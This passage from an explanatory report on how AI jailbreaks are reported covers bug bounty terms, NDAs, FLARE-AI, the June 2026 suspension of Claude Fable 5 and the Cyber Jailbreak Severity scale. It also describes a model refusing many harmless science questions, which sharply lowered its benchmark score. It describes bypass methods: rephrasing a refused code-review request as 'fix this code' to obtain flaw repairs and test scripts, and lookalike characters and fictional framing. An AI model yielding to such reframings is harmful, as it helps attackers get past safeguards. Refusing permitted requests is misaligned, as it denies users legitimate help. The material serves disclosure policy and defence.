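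The third step, the fix, causes more trouble. As with GCG in 2023, the company can quickly block her exact wording, but a slightly different wording may still work. A software embargo can end when the fix is released, but if no one can say when a jailbreak is fixed, a company could extend the embargo indefinitely.

She also has two other companies to deal with. Suppose the first blocks the jailbreak after two weeks, the second needs ten weeks and the third never replies. If she publishes when the first company is ready, the second company's chatbot stays exposed for eight weeks and the third's stays exposed until someone acts. If she waits for all three, the third company's silence could keep her from ever publishing. There can also be many more than three companies to notify. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting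 a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling out forms.

The last problem is publication, because her report on the jailbreak includes a chatbot's instructions for a weapon, which stay just as dangerous after all three companies have blocked the prompt. A report on the browser bug might include a small program that steals a test password, but that program becomes useless once everyone has updated.

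### What the developers accept in 2026

Most large software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. AI developers run them too, but often exclude jailbreaks or cover them under special terms. The table shows what the main developers offered for jailbreaks in mid-2026.

| Route | Scope | Confidentiality | Payment for a jailbreak | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
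| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | No general right |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic cyber program | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, from anyone | No non-disclosure agreement | None | Yes, once the timing is agreed |
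| Google | Excluded from the bounty; feedback buttons in each product | No agreement to sign | None | Not restricted, but Google asks for notice |
| Meta | Excluded from the bounty | No jailbreak program | None | No jailbreak program |
| xAI | Excluded from the bounty; an email address | No published terms for jailbreaks | None | No published terms for jailbreaks |

OpenAI and Anthropic pay well for the jailbreaks that worry them most. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the program permanent. Under the April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the winning prompt had to get the model to answer all five of the company's biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The program's non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, reply, finding and communication.

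Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) similarly gives accepted participants free access to a model protected by the company's current classifiers, along with a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic uses an internal grading scale to decide how much an answer is worth. Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones".

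OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, but jailbreaks are out of scope. The program does accept prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. That threshold avoids Google's problem with reproducing reports, since an employee who tries such an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once.

Anthropic treats jailbreaks for hacking very differently from those for biology. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic announced a program on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for hacking-related jailbreaks of that model, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks by severity. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other companies. These terms are close to the usual ones for reporting a software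 flaw, except that many software companies would pay for the report.

Meta pays bounties only for privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave listed Meta among the companies that still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026. xAI directs people to email jailbreaks to its safety team and pays up to $20,000 only for security flaws, such as access to other people's accounts.

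### Why Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks

Google has explained its exclusion in more detail than the others. It gave three reasons in its review of the program's first year:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same one.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and eliminating them all may be infeasible.

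The first reason applies when a user makes a chatbot swear, but not when a jailbreak gives someone a weapon recipe, because the people at risk are outside the session. OpenAI and Anthropic get around the second reason by paying only for jailbreaks that answer most or all of a fixed set of questions, and by keeping the final decision to themselves. This makes their bounties manageable, but participants complain that they can't see how the companies grade their work.

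The third reason is consistent with the impossibility theorems, but it is a better argument against promising to pay for every jailbreak than against receiving reports. A company can read an email about a jailbreak without having a rule for duplicates. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm, said that researchers kept asking it to include them, and planned to give some researchers grants to study them.

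When Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025, it kept the exclusion. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company says a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asks people to use the reporting functions in its products. The top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that change a victim's account or data.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those functions. One is a thumbs-down button with a choice of labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Another is a form for reporting unlawful content, which warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both let a user complain about a particular reply, but neither has a place to describe a method that would produce many such replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, because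 some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. That is compatible with Google's third reason, since a company may be able to block the class that a researcher reports but still be unable to find every other class.

Google's stated policy on secrecy is closer to computer security custom than that of either biology bounty. Google requires reasonable notice before publication from anyone who wants a reward, but says that it doesn't control what people disclose: "we buy bugs, not silence". Because Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, the policy is less useful to people who find them than it could be.

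### An unanswered report and the objection to NDAs

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, sent xAI a universal jailbreak through the address the company gives for such reports. He included screenshots of several harmful replies, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it takes every safety report seriously, and one this serious deserved an answer. But one email can't establish how xAI usually handles reports, and someone may have read his without replying.

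Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers, published their essay ten months later. They argue that a person with a dangerous jailbreak has two bad choices, signing an NDA that may silence them permanently or posting the jailbreak publicly, as many do on X. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at these companies, finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act.

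They go slightly too far in writing that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly to developers. Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address that anyone can use to report them. The policy also contains a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith. But because jailbreaks are outside the program, a researcher can't be sure that either this promise or the company's commitment to acknowledge reports within three business days applies to her.

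Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to NDAs in bug bounties generally. The essay quotes her asking why people would agree to one just to point out a company's flaws, perhaps for no money. Researchers who sign give up the right to publish, which is their only way to pressure the company to fix the flaw, before they know whether the company will accept their report. If the company rejects it, they may have nothing to show for their work.

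The NDAs cause a second problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. In the invented example, it is unclear whether a researcher who took her jailbreak to Anthropic's biology bounty could tell the other two companies about it without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic already works with coordinated disclosure in two other settings. In its general policy for ordinary security flaws, it promises never to restrict reports to other organisations. It also has written principles, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for when its own tools find flaws in other people's software.

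Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic's hacking program is so much more open than its biology bounty. Anthropic badly needed to show the US government a credible process after the Fable 5 suspension, and no comparable crisis has happened over biology. This may well explain the timing, but the two subjects also differ in a way that favors openness for hacking. Defenders can patch software once they know what a model can do to it, but there is no comparable fix to protect people from a pathogen. Anthropic's willingness to drop the NDA for hacking therefore doesn't prove that it could safely do so for biology.

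The essay also suggests that some companies may prefer not to answer. It cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that an overworked safety team could also explain the silence. Ignoring a report may not protect a company much, because the sender keeps a copy.

### What should stay secret

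The best argument for a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is that the report may contain dangerous information. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak with the model's replies, readers can copy weapon instructions straight from the post or use the prompt to get more. The company can eventually stop the prompt from working, but it can't stop readers from copying the instructions.

There is also a reason to keep the full prompt secret after one company has fixed the jailbreak, because it may still work on another company's chatbot, or on an open model that people have already downloaded and nobody can update. Publishing Anthropic's biology questions would show attackers which information the company considers most dangerous, and Anthropic would have to write new questions for the next round of testing. Anthropic also sometimes asks bounty participants to attack unreleased classifiers, and many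 companies would want to keep such testing confidential.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. They would let NDAs cover harmful replies and full prompts, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies. The disagreement is therefore much narrower than it first appears, and concerns disclosing facts such as that someone found a universal jailbreak for a particular model in March, the company confirmed it in April, and it stopped working in June.

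Those facts would encourage an attacker somewhat, particularly before June, but they wouldn't tell him what to type. Customers and governments could use them to compare companies. Under the current biology bounties, outsiders may be unable to tell a company that receives ten universal jailbreaks from one that receives none. Secrecy about the number of successful reports mostly protects the company, unlike secrecy about the weapon instructions, which protects the public.

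The NDAs may also deter some of the skilled testers the companies want. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on the technology forum Hacker News that were mostly critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One commenter with relevant interests thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away. The companies presumably know how many people applied, but they haven't said whether the terms deterred anyone.

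### One report for every affected company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their NDAs, publish grading rules, and routinely share jailbreak data, all starting right away. The rules would be detailed enough for a biosecurity or hacking expert to apply, and would allow an appeal to an independent expert. If a company's leadership overruled the independent expert, the company would have to count that decision in its published statistics. Companies would share jailbreak data through an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged among its members.

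The essay's request for year-round bounties was partly out of date when it appeared on 3 August 2026. Anthropic's biology bounty was already ongoing, and OpenAI had made its own permanent in July. But neither company had a year-round paid program for jailbreaks in every dangerous subject.

For the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse. The researcher with the chemical weapon jailbreak would prove her identity and submit one report. Outside specialists would check whether the instructions were dangerous, using a scale that all the developers had helped write. The clearinghouse would then notify all three companies and the relevant government bodies on the same day, with the same deadline. After the deadline, she could publish a general account under her own name and collect a bounty funded jointly by the companies. The silent company could no longer block publication, and the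 public would learn how long each company took.

The proposal depends on companies paying for a body that publishes their failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers would hear about more flaws before criminals used them, and would be less embarrassed when a jailbreak became public. That may persuade a company that already does well on such tests, but it's much less clear why a company that ignores emailed reports would join. Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from these rules, though that doesn't make their complaints less accurate.

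### From safe harbor to FLARE-AI

Other researchers had been working toward a shared reporting system since 2024. Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues first called for a safe harbor to protect people who test AI systems in good faith from legal trouble. They also argued that disclosure programs should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. Some of them then tried out flaw reporting with hundreds of people at DEF CON, where the OLMo bounty took place.

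In March 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy published a fuller plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper recommends three practices borrowed from software security: evaluators submit reports, developers run disclosure programs that can handle flaws shared by many systems, and developers promise evaluators a safe harbor. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes the plan's parts, which include a standard report form, legal wording that developers could copy to protect researchers, and designs for "flaw bounties". HackerOne, which runs bounty programs as a business and would gain from having more of them, supported the plan in a post by its chief legal and policy officer and a colleague (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*).

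FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, turns the report form into software. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers who file reports wanted a short form, but the companies wanted details, because "Claude" in a report could mean any of several models, used through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. As a compromise, the software requires only six answers and shows further questions, up to 30 in all, when they apply.

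At the end, the form produces a standard report and suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive it. The reporter can send it to all of them at once or download it and send it herself. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, so the form asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting it. Only one of the 12 older systems in the survey gave any guidance on such material.

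FLARE-AI's most useful connection may be the one to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI reports can go into the system CERT/CC uses for ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC's experts review a report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number, as they do for software bugs. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project from Carnegie Mellon, says AI researchers need to come into the security field, learn what they can and change what needs changing.

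This would save the researcher with three affected companies from filling out three forms, and might also solve the problem of choosing a common deadline. It wouldn't make the companies fix anything, and it can't help a bounty participant whose NDA forbids her to report the jailbreak elsewhere. Sending a report to a dozen organisations also gives each of them the evidence in it, so for a weapons jailbreak a researcher would do better to describe the model's replies than to attach them.

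At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A month later, the Linux Foundation asked for comments on a related proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Nvidia, Cisco and three other companies had led the drafting. Organisations would use the exchange to share details of AI security incidents and misbehaving agents in confidence, and an industry alliance would notify the others affected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It is meant for organisations reporting what went wrong in their own systems, so a lone researcher with a jailbreak would still need something like FLARE-AI, or a company that responds to emailed reports.

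## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon took a jailbreak report to the White House, and within about a day the US government's response had forced Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, offline. People who find a jailbreak usually struggle to get even one company's attention.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used.

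Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what happened next. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to report a jailbreak. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it didn't explain. A letter imposing export controls followed before 6 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

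US export controls also apply inside the country, because giving controlled technology to a noncitizen counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered every foreign national anywhere, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

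### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, who read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". After several more steps, some manual, they had scripts for testing whether the fixes worked.

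A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repair reveals the flaw. Suppose a login page accepts any password longer than 500 characters. If Fable 5 adds a length check, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see the flaw. A script that tests the repair would submit a 501-character password and confirm that the page rejects it. The same script would log someone in to a website that still uses the old code.

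This may explain why people gave such different descriptions of what could be the same few scripts. Moussouris writes about scripts that test patches. Anthropic reported that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*) that the company worried about Fable writing "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws.

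Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The accounts and the interests behind them

| Party | View of the finding | Interest |
|---|---|---|
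| Trump administration | A jailbreak that Anthropic should have fixed, or paused access over | Responsible for national security, and already in a long dispute with Anthropic |
| Amazon | According to Axios's sources, access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security | Major investor in Anthropic, and offers its models through AWS |
| Anthropic | Minor, narrow and reproducible on weaker models | Its best public model was offline |
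| Moussouris | Ordinary defensive work | Chosen by Anthropic, and a long-time critic of broad export controls |
| Signers of an open letter | Nothing that other models couldn't do | Security professionals who want to use such models |
| CNAS | Severity still contested | A think tank proposing that the government grade jailbreaks itself |

The administration objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident", and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. But Anthropic could hardly have fixed it that Friday, since the model did not return with a new classifier until 19 days later, so a pause was all it could have offered immediately. How long Anthropic had known about the finding matters here, but Kahn (2026),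 in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted the company.

An official also told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. This is the better argument for the government's position. If Fable's safeguards are all that separates the public from Mythos, it is worrying that three ordinary words got past them within days, even if the words unlocked nothing new. Qi and colleagues' definition of security supports this argument because they treat the guardrail as worth protecting in its own right. But nobody has publicly shown that Amazon's technique reached the abilities that make Mythos unusual. Kahn notes that Mythos can find several flaws and chain them into an attack by itself, an ability the technique did not unlock.

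In its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government blocking unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. The company had an obvious commercial reason to call the finding minor. But it also named the weaker models that had reproduced the results, so anyone with Amazon's report could check that claim.

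Few people had the report, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An unnamed official called her a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address anything she wrote about the report.

Moussouris drew on earlier experience in objecting to the order. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She was in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. She thought the Fable order would similarly hurt defenders without slowing attackers.

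Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn counted about 100 signers on 15 June, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, and Axios later counted nearly 150. The signers accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but argued that these models are "not uniquely good" at doing so. They also thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were advancing rapidly.

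According to Moussouris, her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought about current models' abilities but weak evidence about the report itself. The letter is also a little surprising, because people in computer security often treat any bypass as a failure. A large group of them instead judged this one by its uplift, meaning what it adds to an attacker's existing tools, and concluded that it added almost nothing.

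Stamos feared that the order had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Companies may already have become more careful. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reported that OpenAI, apparently alarmed, was releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages.

### Did anyone have a universal jailbreak?

Anthropic and CNAS seem to disagree about how well Fable 5's safeguards did in testing. In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. On 30 June it reported that still nobody had found one.

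CNAS cites a result from Anthropic's own model card for Fable 5 that sounds much worse. According to CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and within days extended it to agentic work over many turns. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, though a reader could easily assume it was because CNAS's preceding sentence describes AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

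Both accounts can be true, because a jailbreak can last through a long task and still unlock only a few kinds of request. But Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities" without specifying how wide. FAR.AI's test and Anthropic's own earlier bounty testing both set a minimum share of requests that a jailbreak had to unlock. AISI's jailbreak could be narrow, or fall just short of whatever threshold Anthropic uses. The share of test requests it unlocked would help to settle this, but neither Anthropic's June posts nor CNAS's article gives that number.

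Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5 with methods that included lookalike characters and fictional stories. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats this claim as an allegation. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both held up in FAR.AI's July test, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

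### The safety margin and the price of the fix

Defenders and attackers make many of the same hacking requests, so Anthropic doesn't try to block them all. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
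| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless and calls this buffer the safety margin. Similarly, an airport metal detector set to beep at belt buckles annoys passengers but is less likely to miss a gun. Someone who gets a buckle past the detector has beaten it without bringing a weapon on board.

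Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier release. It calls a jailbreak minor if it gets the model to answer a request within that margin, narrow harmful if it unlocks a particular dangerous behavior, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. It classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, including Amazon's finding, as minor.

The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic decides where the margin ends, and it published the detailed list only after it had called Amazon's finding minor. The list also classes finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't find it and low-risk if they can, so the same request can change category when a competitor releases a better model.

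Before bringing Fable back, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic concedes that the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this.

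When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Someone who tries Amazon's technique on Fable today may therefore get much the same result from Opus. The new classifier adds protection mainly where Fable would have found a flaw that Opus couldn't.

The new classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how many. As a hypothetical example, suppose users send a million debugging requests a day, 100 of them from attackers using Amazon's technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks another 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 of the attackers' requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless requests for each malicious one. That could be worthwhile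 if the technique gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic's own tests suggest that it didn't.

Moussouris had written that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defense. Anthropic did block the particular technique, so she was wrong if that counts as fixing it. But she was right that the attempt would make the model less useful for defense, because an attacker and the programmer who maintains a piece of code can send exactly the same request for a repair, and a classifier given only the request cannot tell them apart. Willison (2026) also thought the government's position absurd, because coding models exist to fix bugs, and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

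Users had complained about Fable's strictness even before the new classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, placing second. With refusals counted as wrong answers, it scored 55.56% and placed 94th. Those refusals concern science more than hacking, so they show how much a wide safety margin can reduce a model's usefulness but don't measure the effect of the June fix. Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology, and its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now blocks many fewer harmless questions.

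### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Everyone in the dispute used the word "jailbreak", but they had no agreed way to rate how serious this one was. Software companies have had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, for nearly two decades. In July, Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for hacking-related jailbreaks. It wrote the draft with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose own finding was the kind the scale is meant to rate.

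The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five bands: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one. To place a jailbreak in a band, an assessor scores it on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It scores highest if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts.
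- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The assessor adds up the scores to get an initial band. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

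The final rating can be higher than the initial band but not lower. It can be raised, for example, if the jailbreak has produced a serious new flaw in widely used software or if there is no quick way to block it. Because the rating can't be lowered, a company can't calculate an embarrassing result and then explain it away, but it can still give low scores on the axes in the first place.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it gave an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. The same output from a jailbroken model today would provide no capability gain, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

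This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it can hide the combined harm from many. Suppose five companies each sell a model that can write the same dangerous attack once jailbroken. If the other companies' models count as existing tools, each company can give its own jailbreak a capability gain of zero by pointing to the other four. All five scores would be correct, even though the five models together endanger the public. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreak of Grok 4.5 shows that this problem is not purely hypothetical.

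### Scoring the Amazon finding

Four days before Anthropic announced its criteria, CNAS proposed its own. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and then judge its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. The table applies both sets of criteria to Amazon's finding. The scores are illustrations based on public descriptions of the report, and neither Anthropic nor CNAS has published them.

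| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's axes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add to existing tools? | Capability gain: 0 | Unlocks: lowest level | Weaker models reproduced the results in Anthropic's tests |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth: 1 | Universality: several prompts in one domain | It worked on a number of flaws, all by asking for repairs |
| How long a task does it last through? | No axis | Depth: a conversation of several turns | The researchers used a multistep process |
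| How much skill does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization: 2 | No separate axis | The request is simple, but the scripts took manual work |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability: 4 | Diffusion: highest level | News sites printed the three words |

Under Anthropic's draft, the zero for capability gain in the first row makes the finding CJS-0, even though the other axes total seven. If an official doubted Anthropic's tests and scored capability gain as 1, the other axes would count and the total would be 8 out of 16, assuming each axis goes up to 4. A one-point disagreement on one axis therefore decides whether the finding is merely informational or gets half the possible points. With this scale, the two sides would still have disagreed in June, but they would have known to argue about capability gain.

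Settling that question takes time, because scoring capability gain requires running the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic did. The government and the company had less than a day between Amazon's call and the order. Anthropic now promises to start on preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A CJS-0 finding wouldn't trigger that promise, so if Anthropic did the scoring, the scale would have supported its decision to leave Fable online.

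CNAS's system has no rule that lets one axis override the others, and CNAS doesn't explain how to combine them. An official could point to the jailbreak's high rating on the diffusion axis, and Anthropic could point to its low rating on the unlocks axis. CNAS lists possible responses, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access, and says higher risk should bring a stronger response. A jailbreak that gives people what they can already get elsewhere would seem to call for a patch, but the government's order in June led to the strongest response, cutting off public access.

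### Criticism and the November revision

Security practitioners have often had bad experiences with severity scores. Resilient Cyber welcomes Anthropic's draft but cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by their CVSS severity worked no better than choosing at random. The scores didn't show whether attackers were using a flaw or whether anyone could reach the affected computer. The US government has since stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS scores. Anthropic's draft avoids part of this problem because it compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers have at the time. But it scores a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot the same as a jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems.

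Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies maintaining the scale for their own models. It would rather have a body such as OWASP do this, a security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. Techzine similarly complains that Anthropic is trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. It also notes that the company has begun to replace "jailbreak" with the milder "bypass", though it agrees that Amazon's finding was minor at most.

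In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a common scale for grading jailbreaks (Kumari, in *Explained*). Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* found the scale strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3 each, instead of 0 to 4, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

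The new version defines some of the scores more concretely. A jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works, without being redesigned, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. It gets 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model can do about as much as it could with no safeguards at all. Capability gain still dominates the result, and the baseline still moves as other tools improve, so Amazon's finding would probably get the lowest score again. The Forum adds that a zero means a company can handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies, not that it should ignore it.

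A scale shared by several companies would make it harder for any one of them to invent a flattering category for its own jailbreaks, but the industry would still set the rules. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

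## Whether the model itself can be the adversary

A jailbreak needs a person who wants something from the model, and the severity scales that followed the Fable 5 dispute rate how much the jailbreak helps that person. AI companies now also use agents inside their own networks for work such as writing code and running experiments. An agent there could do damage without any hostile user. Alignment researchers had worried about this for years. Computer security researchers call a similar problem the insider threat, meaning harm from someone who has legitimate access to a system.

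### Insiders, outsiders and AI workers

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, starts with the two ways a company like Facebook protects itself. It treats its users as outsiders. Whatever a user types into a new post, the software must never show them a stranger's private messages. Facebook has too many users for its staff to check what each one does, so it has to rely on fixed, automated rules.

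Facebook's engineers are insiders who write the software and maintain the machines that hold the messages, so no fixed rule can keep them away from everything sensitive. Companies instead have a second engineer approve dangerous commands and review new code before it goes live. This takes a lot of human labour, but there are relatively few engineers. Engineers also can't keep testing the defenses, because a company that catches one trying can often fire them or have them arrested.

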